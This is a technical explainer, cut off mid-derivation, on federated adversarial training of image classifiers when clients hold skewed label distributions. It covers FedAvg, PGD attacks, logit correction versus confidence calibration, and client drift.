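# Adversarial training in federated learning with skewed labels, and the calibration problems it creates

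## Federated learning, adversarial training and two meanings of calibration

Federated learning lets several data holders train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each holder, such as a hospital, bank or phone user, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them. As with other neural networks, an attacker can make the resulting classifier give a wrong answer by changing an input very slightly. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which trains a model on such altered inputs. In federated adversarial training (FAT), every data holder does this locally. FAT works tolerably well when the holders have similar data. When they hold different mixes of classes (one clinic sees mostly healthy patients, another mostly tumours), accuracy and resistance to attack both fall, and the model's stated confidence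 can be wrong in a different way for each holder. Researchers have proposed corrections, many of them called "calibration", a word with two distinct meanings in this literature.

### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. They had mobile phones in mind, where bandwidth is scarce and computation nearly free, so the algorithm has each data holder, or client, do a good deal of work between messages. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server sends the current parameters $\theta$ to the clients, or to a random fraction of them. Client $i$ copies them into a local model and runs stochastic gradient descent, which lowers the loss a little at a time on small batches of examples, for a set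 number of passes (epochs) over its own $n_i$ examples. It sends the resulting parameters $\theta_i$ back, and the server forms the new global model as a weighted average over the $m$ participating clients:

$$\theta \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{n_i}{n}\,\theta_i, \qquad n = \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i .$$

A client with 3,000 images therefore counts three times as much as one with 1,000. The next round starts from the average.

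Averaging two neural networks does not always produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this second case, since every round restarts all the clients from the same parameters. But the two sets of 600 images were random samples from one pool. Data split this way are called IID (independent and identically distributed), and each client's loss then equals, in expectation, the loss on all the clients' data. On non-IID data, a client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall loss, and the client may spend its local epochs moving toward parameters that work poorly for the other clients.

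### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the form of adversarial training on which the federated work builds. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues let an adversary alter each input first:

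$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The condition on $\delta$ means no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the permitted change to each input that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which searches for parameters that keep the loss low despite that change.

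For a neural network the inner problem has no exact solution that anyone can compute cheaply, so training uses an approximation called projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting at or near the original image $x$, the procedure computes how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel, moves every pixel one small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond the limit:

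$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\Pi$ means pulling the image back into $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)$, the set of images within $\epsilon$ of the original. The usual settings for small colour images are a limit $\epsilon$ of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel of value 100 can end anywhere between 92 and 108. Ten steps of 2 in the same direction would move it 20 units, so the limit does restrict the attack, which has enough steps to reach the limit and still change direction. *CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a method that corrects the logits for each client's class frequencies, uses these values. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps.

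Adversarial training lowers natural accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, even when all the data is in one place. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the large network of Mądry and colleagues reached a natural accuracy of 95.2% when trained on unaltered images and 87.3% when trained adversarially. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly under a specified attack, was 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD.

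### The two together

Federated adversarial training puts the PGD loop inside the client's part of a FedAvg round. Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, write it out as an algorithm:

1. The server sends the global parameters to every client.
2. For each batch of its own data, a client generates adversarial examples against its current local model, then updates that model on them. It repeats this for the agreed number of epochs.
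3. The client sends its parameters back, and the server averages them.

Each client generates its own adversarial examples against a model already shaped by its data, and these examples never leave the client. In a preliminary test with two clients holding IID parts of CIFAR-10, Shah and colleagues found that averaging also helps in adversarial training. The averaged model had a clearly lower loss than either client's model on both natural and adversarial images.

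Ten-step PGD needs ten extra gradient calculations for every batch, which is a burden on a small device. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain-computer interfaces, still follows the same scheme of local generation, local training and aggregation, but replaces PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step of size $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

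Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large $\epsilon$ overfitted to them and had no robustness against PGD. When $\epsilon$ is smaller, the two attacks find similar examples, so FGSM is a reasonable substitute that needs less computation.

The attacker discussed here alters the inputs of a finished model at test time, and the clients who trained it are honest. Much of the writing on "robust" federated learning concerns a different danger, in which some clients are malicious. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attacks, in which a client may flip the labels in its own data or send the server doctored parameters to damage the global model during training. Adversarial training does not defend against this, and malicious clients can undo its benefit with little effect on natural accuracy. In *FAT*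 (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), an attacker controlled 24 of 51 clients while the server used an aggregation rule meant to discard outlying updates. Natural accuracy on handwritten digits stayed at 94%, but robust accuracy fell from 93% to at most 46%.

That paper was also the first to combine federated learning with adversarial training. Zizzo and colleagues had each client use adversarial examples for only part of its data. If $\tilde{x}_{ij}$ is the altered version of client $i$'s example $x_{ij}$, and $n_i'$ is the number of examples the client alters, the local objective is

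$$\min_{\theta_i}\;\frac{1}{n_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n_i'}\ell\big(f_{\theta_i}(\tilde{x}_{ij}),y_{ij}\big)+\sum_{j=n_i'+1}^{n_i}\ell\big(f_{\theta_i}(x_{ij}),y_{ij}\big)\Big).$$

Chen and colleagues later named this method MixFAT, and the papers that followed regularly use it as a baseline. The mixture was partly necessary because training on FE-MNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from some 3,500 users, failed to converge when half or all of each batch was adversarial from the start. It converged when Zizzo and colleagues kept the adversarial share at 10% for the first 200 rounds and then raised it to 80% for the remaining 2,300.

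*Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the result as a large gap between federated and centralized adversarial training, especially on non-IID data. The original figures are more mixed. On FE-MNIST, natural accuracy was 72.3% for the federated model and 82.1% for a centralized one. That 9.8-point gap is about twice the gap on CIFAR-10 divided into equal parts (70.3% against 75.2%). In robust accuracy, the FE-MNIST gap was only 3.5 points (33.7% against 37.2%), close to the 3 points on CIFAR-10 and well below the 11 points on Fashion-MNIST, which was also divided into equal parts. The centralized FE-MNIST model also used a different optimizer, and FE-MNIST users differ in their handwriting as well as in which characters they write, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of differences in class mix.

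### Label skew and how experiments produce it

Label skew is the name for a difference in class mix and nothing else. Write $p_i(y)$ for client $i$'s class prior, the share of each class in its data, and $p_i(x\mid y)$ for the distribution of inputs within a class. Chen and colleagues call the labels skewed if, for every pair of clients $i \neq u$,

$$p_i(y)\neq p_u(y)\ \text{for some class } y, \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_i(x\mid y)=p_u(x\mid y)\ \text{for all } x,y.$$

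In the hospital example, the clinics see tumours at different rates, but a scan of a given kind of tumour looks the same wherever it was taken. Scanners differ, so the second condition is an idealization, but it means that whatever goes wrong must come from the priors. *FedCal* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which measures and corrects confidence errors across clients, uses the same definition.

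Researchers rarely have real clients to study, so they divide a benchmark such as CIFAR-10 unevenly among simulated clients, which guarantees the second condition. They divide the data in two main ways.

The more common method draws random proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to one. Chen and colleagues make a separate draw for each class to set what fraction of it goes to each client. A smaller value of the parameter $\beta$ makes the split more skewed. With five clients, each gets a fifth of every class on average, but the standard deviation of that share is about 0.02 at $\beta = 100$, 0.21 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.33 at $\beta = 0.1$. *CalFAT* uses $\beta = 0.1$ by default, and at that value a client typically has few or no examples of several classes.

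Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew once per client instead of once per class, to set each client's mix of classes. As their parameter grows, all clients approach the same mix, and as it shrinks to zero, each client is left with a single class. They gave each of 100 clients exactly 500 images, whereas dealing out data class by class leaves some clients with far more data than others, and so with more weight in the FedAvg average. The same parameter value can therefore describe rather different data splits. Authors also disagree on what counts as a lot of skew. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which also draws per client and calls the procedure common practice, treats a parameter value of 0.5 as severe.

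Shah and colleagues introduced the other kind of split, which Zhu and colleagues also use. Its proportions are fixed. With $K$ clients, the experimenter divides the classes equally among them, then gives each client $s\%$ of the data of every class that belongs to another client and $(100-(K-1)s)\%$ of each of its own. For CIFAR-10 with five clients and $s = 2$, each client has two classes of its own and receives 92% of the data in each. Since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, each client gets 4,600 images of each of its own two classes and 100 of each of the other eight, or 10,000 in all. Every client has the same amount of data and some examples of every class. Methods that need at least a few examples of each class are therefore easier to apply here than under a Dirichlet split at 0.1.

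This split isolates the effect of skew better than FE-MNIST did. Shah and colleagues trained the same networks on the whole data set in one place, on five clients with IID data, and on five clients with the $s\%$ split. For one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 42% centralized, 42% federated with IID data and 36% federated with skewed labels; natural accuracy was 75%, 74.5% and 67%. On a set of handwritten letters and digits, robust accuracy was 72%, 72% and 58%. In these runs, nearly all of the loss in accuracy came with the skew rather than with distributing the training.

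### The attacks used for scoring

Robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack, because a weak attack makes any model look robust. Four attacks recur in this literature, normally at the same limit of 8/255. FGSM takes a single step, and PGD-20 runs PGD for 20 steps. CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, replaces the cross-entropy with a loss that compares the correct class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes, and usually runs PGD on that loss. AutoAttack, or AA, combines several attacks that need no hand-tuning and counts an image as safe only if all of them fail. Tests normally assume that the attacker knows all the model's parameters, which is realistic in federated learning because every client receives them.

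The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for ordinary PGD-based adversarial training in one centralized setting and two federated settings with skewed labels. The networks and data splits differ between columns, so the results are comparable only within a column.

| Test images | Mądry and colleagues, centralized | Chen and colleagues, Dirichlet split | Zhu and colleagues, $s\%$ split |
|---|---|---|---|
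| Unaltered | 87.3% | 47.0% | 58.1% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 28.7% | 40.1% |
| PGD-20 | 45.8% | 26.7% | 32.6% |
| CW | 46.8% | 24.4% | 30.9% |
| AutoAttack | not run | 22.5% | 29.2% |

FGSM is the weakest attack throughout. CW is slightly stronger than PGD-20 in the federated results and slightly weaker in the centralized one, so the two are best treated as close in strength. AutoAttack is usually the strongest, but in some of Chen and colleagues' runs at $\beta = 0.05$ it is weaker than CW by a fraction of a point, which is odd for a suite of attacks.

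A model can also defeat one attack without being robust, if its gradients stop giving the attack useful directions. Zizzo and colleagues produced such a model on purpose by having a malicious client steer a digit classifier until it scored 82% against standard PGD. The same model scored 0.3% when they rescaled the logits before computing the gradient. Training without a malicious client can cause a milder version of the problem. Their FE-MNIST models lost a further 10 to 20% of robust accuracy when PGD had 100 steps and 40 random restarts.

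### Two things called calibration

In *CalFAT* and many similar papers, calibration means adjusting the class scores during training for how common each class is at the client. "Logit correction" is a clearer name for this. A client whose images are nearly all cats and dogs can lower its loss by favouring those classes, whatever the picture shows. The correction adds the logarithm of each class's local frequency to its logit before the client computes the loss. The added term accounts for the imbalance, so learning it does less to lower the loss. The aim is to improve both natural and robust accuracy.

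In the older sense, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If it gives each of ten patients a 0.1 probability of cancer, about one of them should have it. Peng and colleagues use the word in this sense, and they note that earlier federated methods with "calibration" in their names do something else. The unambiguous term is "confidence calibration". In practice, researchers mostly check only the top prediction. They treat the probability of the model's chosen class as its confidence and compare that with how often the choice is right.

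The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_b$, and averages those differences weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{M}\frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{conf}(B_b)-\mathrm{acc}(B_b)\big|.$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions that fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of them are right, so its accuracy is 0.80. The second has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.65, and 30 are right, so its accuracy is 0.75. The model is overconfident by 0.15 in the first bin and underconfident by 0.10 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. Without bins, the gap between its average confidence of 0.83 and its accuracy of 0.78 would be only 0.05,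 because most of the error would cancel.

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained model's logits by a single positive number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers the confidence, and a $T$ below 1 does the opposite. One chooses $T$ to minimize the cross-entropy on labelled validation data that the model did not train on.

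Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, which preserves their order, so predictions and accuracy don't change. Logit correction adds a different amount to each class's logit and can change which class ranks first. For example, the softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T = 2$ these become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the model still predicts the first class, but with less confidence. If the classes make up 10%, 60% and 30% of a client's data, adding the logarithm of each share to the original logits gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.61 and 0.11, and the model predicts the second class.

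## Why skewed labels pull the clients' models apart

Chen and colleagues measured how much label skew lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10, using five clients and a small convolutional network. The table shows their results for FedPGD (their name for plain PGD-based adversarial training inside FedAvg) and the partly adversarial MixFAT. They measured robust accuracy against PGD-20.

| | Even labels | β = 0.3 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
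|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGD, natural | 75.89% | 56.12% | 52.22% | 46.96% | 47.13% |
| FedPGD, robust | 42.16% | 28.29% | 28.59% | 26.74% | 25.03% |
| MixFAT, natural | 79.62% | 58.93% | 54.85% | 53.35% | 49.10% |
| MixFAT, robust | 37.57% | 28.00% | 28.46% | 26.27% | 25.24% |

FedPGD loses a little over a third of both its natural and its robust accuracy between even labels and β = 0.1. Most of this loss has occurred by β = 0.3, and further skew reduces robust accuracy only slightly. The small reversals along the rows probably come from the random splits, since with only five clients one split can be easier than another at the same β.

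Accuracy falls further when the labels are more skewed. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) gave each client only two classes. Natural accuracy fell from 66.23% with even labels to 26.67%, and robust accuracy fell from 51.51% to about 25% (the paper gives both 24.54% and 25.54%). When the clients shared 40% of their data, natural accuracy rose to 70.09% and robust accuracy to 54.79%. Both figures are higher than with even labels, so sharing must have helped by giving each client more data as well as a better mix of classes. However, sharing data gives up part of the reason for using federated learning.

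Skewed labels also hurt ordinary federated training, so the basic cause of the harm does not depend on attacks. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022), which introduced a correction called FedLC, reports that the accuracy of plain FedAvg on CIFAR-10 fell by 26 points when each client had about two classes and by 14 points at β = 0.2. FedPGD lost 24 points of natural accuracy at β = 0.2, but the two set-ups differ too much to attribute the extra 10 points to adversarial training.

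### One image, several correct answers

A classifier trained with cross-entropy learns to estimate $p_i(y\mid x)$, the probability of class $y$ given input $x$ in client $i$'s own data. By Bayes' rule,

$$p_i(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p_i(y)}{\sum_{c} p(x\mid c)\,p_i(c)}.$$

The term $p(x\mid y)$ has no client subscript because, under label skew, inputs of a given class look alike everywhere. The prior $p_i(y)$ does differ, so the left-hand side generally differs too. With two classes the rule is easier to read as odds:

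$$\frac{p_i(A\mid x)}{p_i(B\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid A)}{p(x\mid B)}\times\frac{p_i(A)}{p_i(B)}.$$

Suppose an input is twice as likely under class A as under class B. At a client where 90% of the data is A and 10% is B, the odds of A are 2 × 9 = 18 to 1, so the correct probability of A is 18/19, or 0.947. At a client with the proportions reversed, the odds are 2 × 1/9, and the correct probability is 2/11, or 0.182. The first client should therefore predict A and the second should predict B. If the two hold equal amounts of data, the classes are equally common in the pooled data, and the correct probability is 0.667. Each client's probability is correct for its own data, so more local data or a better network would only bring each model closer to its local probability.

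The effect depends on overlap between the classes. If an input could only have come from class A, the first ratio is infinite, and every client with any A in its data should give the same answer. Most CIFAR-10 photographs are that clear to a person, but a network classifies them using only the features it has learned, which leave the class of many images uncertain. Even with evenly spread labels, the FedPGD model misclassified about a quarter of unaltered images and more than half of attacked ones.

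Some papers define label skew differently. The FedLC paper assumes that $p_i(y\mid x)$ is the same at every client while the priors vary. So does *FedCC* (2026), in which clients exchange predictions on public data instead of parameters. When classes overlap, this assumption conflicts with a shared $p(x\mid y)$. Yet FedLC's derivation divides the prior out of $p(y\mid x)$ to leave only $p(x\mid y)$, a step that makes sense if the clients share $p(x\mid y)$.

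### What the theory proves

Chen and colleagues state the Bayes argument as a lemma. If the labels are skewed and the class conditionals $p(x\mid y)$ have the same support (any input possible under one class is possible under all), then for any two clients $i$ and $u$ there are some $x$ and $y$ with $p_i(y\mid x)\neq p_u(y\mid x)$.

If both clients have the same set of classes and the two probabilities agree everywhere, substituting Bayes' rule on both sides and cancelling the shared $p(x\mid y)$ leaves $p_i(x)/p_i(y)=p_u(x)/p_u(y)$. Integrating over all $x$ turns each numerator into 1, so $p_i(y)=p_u(y)$ for every class, which contradicts the assumption of skew. If one client lacks a class that the other has, the correct probability for that class is zero everywhere for the first client but not for the second. The proof needs the condition on support because, if the classes never overlapped,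 clients with different proportions of the same classes would have identical correct probabilities.

A proposition then moves from probabilities to parameters. Chen and colleagues assume that some parameter vector $\theta_i^*$ makes the network's output exactly equal to $p_i(y\mid x)$. They measure the spread of the clients' trained parameters $\theta_i$ around their mean $\bar\theta$ by the sample variance

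$$s^2=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert^2 .$$

According to the proposition, if each $\theta_i$ is the maximum likelihood estimate of $\theta_i^*$, then $s^2$ converges with probability one to a nonzero constant, the variance of the $\theta_i^*$, as the clients' data sets grow. The constant cannot be zero because one parameter vector cannot produce two different sets of probabilities. The proof of convergence uses Abraham Wald's 1949 theorem that, under certain conditions, maximum likelihood estimates approach the true parameters.

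Neural networks do not clearly meet those conditions. The true parameters must exist, but a client with no deer images should give deer a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax with finite logits cannot do. Such a client has no finite $\theta_i^*$, and at β = 0.1 most clients lack several classes. The best parameters must also be unique, but swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives a different parameter vector for the same function. Two clients with identical data could therefore end up with very different parameters, so $s^2$ can be nonzero even without skewed labels. Starting every round from the same parameters makes such swaps less likely, but the proof does not use that fact.

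Adversarial training adds another difficulty because Wald's theorem concerns data drawn from a fixed distribution, while adversarial examples change as the client's model changes. Zhu and colleagues note that these examples also inherit the model's bias. Altered images of the same class may therefore look different at different clients, so the clients may not share even $p(x\mid y)$ for the images they train on.

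The proposition also describes clients that fit their own data perfectly, but the FedAvg clients in the experiments train for one epoch per round and then start again from the average. Chen and colleagues do not report $s^2$ for their trained networks. They show that the accuracy of the uncorrected methods fluctuates between rounds, and they hypothesize that differences between local models are the cause.

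Even where the proposition holds, averaging different parameters can still produce a good model. Suppose the two clients in the example have identical networks except for the biases in the last layer, which are constants added to the logits, and that each client's biases equal the logarithms of its priors. Averaging the parameters gives class A a bias of (log 0.9 + log 0.1)/2. Class B gets the same bias, so the two cancel and the averaged model outputs 0.667, the correct answer for the pooled data. Averaging harms the model when a client has no examples of a class, or when the clients' weights and features differ as well as their biases. Both problems follow from the way cross-entropy training changes a network.

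### Pushes without pulls

Write $z_c$ for the logit of class $c$ and $q_c$ for the probability the softmax gives it. For an example of class $y$, the derivative of the cross-entropy is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c}=q_c-\mathbf{1}[c=y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent moves against the derivative. It therefore raises the correct class's logit by an amount proportional to $1-q_y$ and lowers every other logit by an amount proportional to that class's own probability.

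If a client has no deer images, every image it trains on lowers the deer logit. The gradient shrinks as the predicted probability of deer falls, but it never changes sign. In pooled training, once the model gives deer too little probability, the next deer image produces a large loss and a strong gradient that raises the logit.

Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, write out the effect on the last layer. There the logit is the product $w_c^{\top}h$ of a weight vector $w_c$ for the class and the features $h$ that the rest of the network extracts from the image. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the vector to

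$$w_c \leftarrow w_c+\eta\sum_{j:\,y_j=c}(1-q_{j,c})\,h_j-\eta\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq c}q_{j,c}\,h_j .$$

The first sum pulls the vector toward the features of its own class, and the second pushes it away from the features of all other classes. The first sum is empty for a class that is missing from the client's data. Li and colleagues trained a network on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that, after a single epoch, the distance between the vectors for the two missing classes was close to zero. The formula suggests that this happens because the same images push both vectors, and the missing class with the higher probability is pushed harder, so the two classes' scores become more alike. A client with no images of deer or frogs therefore loses both the ability to tell them apart and any tendency to predict them.

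A class can lose ground in the same way when a client has only a few examples of it. The FedLC paper compares the two forces for a rare class $r$ and a common class $j$, with $n_r$ and $n_j$ examples. Averaged over each class's images, one step lowers the rare class's score on its own images when

$$\frac{n_j}{n_r}>\frac{(1-q_r^{(r)})\,\lVert h^{(r)}\rVert^2}{q_r^{(j)}\;h^{(r)}\!\cdot h^{(j)}} .$$

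Here $q_r^{(j)}$ is the average probability that the model gives class $r$ on images of class $j$, and $h^{(j)}$ is the average feature vector of class $j$. The right-hand side is the pull from one rare image divided by the push from one common image. Suppose the model gives the rare class an average probability of 0.5 on rare-class images and 0.05 on common ones, and the overlap $h^{(r)}\!\cdot h^{(j)}$ is half of $\lVert h^{(r)}\rVert^2$. The threshold is then 0.5/(0.05 × 0.5) = 20. With more than 20 common images for each rare one, training makes the model worse at recognizing the rare class, even though the client has examples of it. The threshold falls as the features of the two classes become more alike.

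These effects matter because clients take many steps before their models are averaged. If every client instead computed one gradient on all its data from the same starting parameters, the weighted average of the results would equal one step on the pooled data, and the pushes and pulls would balance as they do there. A client with 14,000 images and a batch size of 128 takes about 110 steps in one epoch, and for each missing class all of them go in the same direction. The features also change, because local training keeps whatever distinguishes the classes the client has, and nothing in it preserves the rest.

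The server then averages vectors that have moved in different directions. In the skewed split that Chen and colleagues use by default, one client holds all 5,000 deer images and has a weight of 23% in the average. The other 77% comes from clients whose training pushed the deer vector away throughout the round. Li and colleagues show the result in a small demonstration with two clients, one holding the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. Halfway through ten rounds, local training had shrunk the vectors for the absent digits toward zero. The averaged vectors no longer pointed at the features of their own classes, and the new global model could do much worse on a client's data than the model that client had just sent in.

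### Accuracy after one local epoch

Chen and colleagues tested the effect directly by giving five clients the same well-trained model, letting each train it for one epoch on its own part of CIFAR-10, and measuring accuracy on every class before any averaging. The clients used FedGAIRAT, a federated form of adversarial training that weights training examples individually and was the best uncorrected method overall. The table gives each client's natural accuracy on each class, followed in brackets by the client's number of training images of that class in the default split. The test almost certainly used that split, because the accuracies follow these counts so closely.

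| Class | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 47.5% (1,117) | 0% (1) | 57.4% (3,730) | 4.2% (151) | 0% (1) |
| Automobile | 0% (30) | 93.2% (4,518) | 0% (74) | 0.6% (378) | 0% (0) |
| Bird | 0% (0) | 0% (304) | 0% (0) | 0% (1) | 63.3% (4,695) |
| Cat | 0% (5) | 81.0% (4,793) | 0% (0) | 0% (29) | 0% (173) |
| Deer | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0.1% (0) | 77.5% (5,000) |
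| Dog | 0% (1) | 0% (0) | 69.8% (2,903) | 2.5% (483) | 8.9% (1,613) |
| Frog | 16.9% (302) | 74.5% (4,693) | 0.1% (0) | 0% (5) | 0% (0) |
| Horse | 0% (16) | 0% (0) | 70.0% (2,636) | 56.1% (2,348) | 0% (0) |
| Ship | 96.6% (2,028) | 0% (0) | 95.0% (2,969) | 0% (3) | 0% (0) |
| Truck | 27.3% (919) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 99.7% (4,081) | 0% (0) |
| Average, FedGAIRAT | 18.8% | 24.9% | 29.2% | 16.3% | 15.0% |
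| Average, corrected loss | 59.9% | 56.9% | 56.6% | 58.5% | 61.0% |

After one epoch, accuracy was zero in 29 of the 50 combinations of client and class. A class's share of the client's data matters more than its number of examples. Client 1 has 302 frog images, which make up 7% of its data, and it recognized 16.9% of the frogs in the test set. Client 2 has 304 bird images, but these are only 2% of its data, and it recognized none of the birds. Client 5 has 1,613 dog images but far more of deer and birds, and it recognized fewer than one in ten dogs. Averaging presumably recovers much of the accuracy lost in local training, since FedGAIRAT's final global model reached 48.4% natural accuracy at the same level of skew, well above any of these clients.

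With Chen and colleagues' loss, which corrects for each client's class frequencies, the clients' average accuracies range from 57% to 61%. Client 5 recognizes 80% of ships, although it has none in its own data. The correction lowers accuracy on some common classes, and client 4's accuracy on trucks drops from 99.7% to 46.9%. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the correction, because the two methods also weight examples differently and generate their attacks with different losses. Still, those differences are unlikely to explain accuracies of zero on more than half of the client-class pairs.

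The robust figures from the same test show the same pattern, averaging 12% to 19% for FedGAIRAT and 24% to 28% for the corrected loss. However, client 5 classified 97.6% of attacked deer correctly but only 77.5% of unaltered deer, even though an attack that raises the loss on the correct class should hardly ever turn a wrong answer into a right one. Perhaps the attacked images were generated using a different model, in which case the alteration could push borderline images toward the client's most common class. This unexplained result makes the robust figures less reliable evidence than the natural ones.

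The same pattern appears in tests without adversarial training. The FedLC paper measured five clients after 400 rounds of ordinary FedAvg. Compared with the global model, local training raised accuracy on each client's common classes, lowered it sharply on rare classes, and brought it almost to zero on missing ones. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning*, repeated the comparison with FedAvg and FedLC. FedLC's correction helped somewhat with rare classes, but accuracy on missing classes still dropped steeply, in one case nearly to zero. They attribute this to the zero prior of a missing class, which removes its term from the corrected loss, so nothing in local training preserves what the model had learned about that class. Chen and colleagues' clients kept much more of their accuracy on missing classes with a closely related correction,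 but they had trained for only one epoch and used a small positive constant to keep the estimated priors above zero.

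## How attacks generated on each client widen the differences

Skewed labels make the clients' models diverge even when the clients train on unaltered images. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training makes them diverge further, because each client's adversarial examples inherit its current model's bias toward the client's common classes, and training on them adds to that bias. To counter this, they propose Slack Federated Adversarial Training (SFAT), in which the server gives more weight to clients with a low adversarial loss.

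### How an attack depends on the client's model

In terms of the logits $z_c$ and the probabilities $q_c$, the chain rule gives the direction in which PGD changes an image as

$$\nabla_x \ell=\sum_{c}\big(q_c-\mathbf{1}[c=y]\big)\,\nabla_x z_c .$$

The attack lowers the correct class's logit and raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to the probability the model already gives that class. Suppose two clients' models both give a photograph of a cat a 0.6 probability of being a cat. The first client has many dog photographs and none of deer, so its model gives dog 0.39 and deer 0.01. The second has many deer and no dogs, and its model gives the reverse. The attack therefore pushes the image almost entirely toward dog at the first client and toward deer at the second. Each model learns to resist the confusion its own attack produces and gets almost no training against the other.

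*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that attacks favour some target classes even in centralized training. It adds a constraint that spreads the attacks more evenly over the wrong classes. Combining this constraint with an attack strength adjusted for each class raised accuracy on the worst class by 5 to 10%.

An attack also makes the client's updates larger. The size of the gradient on the correct class's logit is proportional to $1-q_y$, so an attack that lowers $q_y$ from 0.9 to 0.5 makes that gradient five times as large. A client's parameters can therefore move further under adversarial training even if the altered images carry no bias, which makes the evidence for the conjecture harder to interpret.

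### Drift and the late fall in robust accuracy

Zhu and colleagues measured client drift, the distance $\lVert\theta_i-\theta\rVert_2$ between a client's parameters after local training and the averaged parameters. They trained five clients with skewed labels on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits, using attack limits from 1/255 to 4/255. Drift increased with the strength of the training attack, and they found the same trend on CIFAR-10.

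Robust accuracy also fell more late in training when the training attacks were stronger. On CIFAR-10, it declined markedly in federated adversarial training but not in centralized adversarial training. The gap between the federated model's best and last robust accuracy was 6.33 points with training attacks limited to 2/255, 11.16 points with 4/255 and 13.06 points with 8/255. On SVHN, the gap was 4.65, 5.63 and 6.43 points for limits of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. The test attack had the same strength for all models trained on the same data set.

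These results fit the conjecture, but larger updates would also increase drift, and overfitting could explain part of the late drop. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on new ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each client went through the same 10,000 images 1,000 times, ten in each of 100 rounds. On SVHN, Zhu and colleagues held back a small part of each client's data as a local test set. Robust accuracy was 13 to 22 points lower on that set than on the client's training images. Since the held-back images came from the same client, label skew can't explain much of that gap.

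Ding, An and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*, give the conjecture some theoretical support. Let $R_i$ be client $i$'s expected adversarial loss, $R$ the average over the clients, and $\rho$ the strength of the attack. They prove that

$$\lVert\nabla R_i(\theta)-\nabla R(\theta)\rVert\le(2\rho L_z+6L)\,D_i .$$

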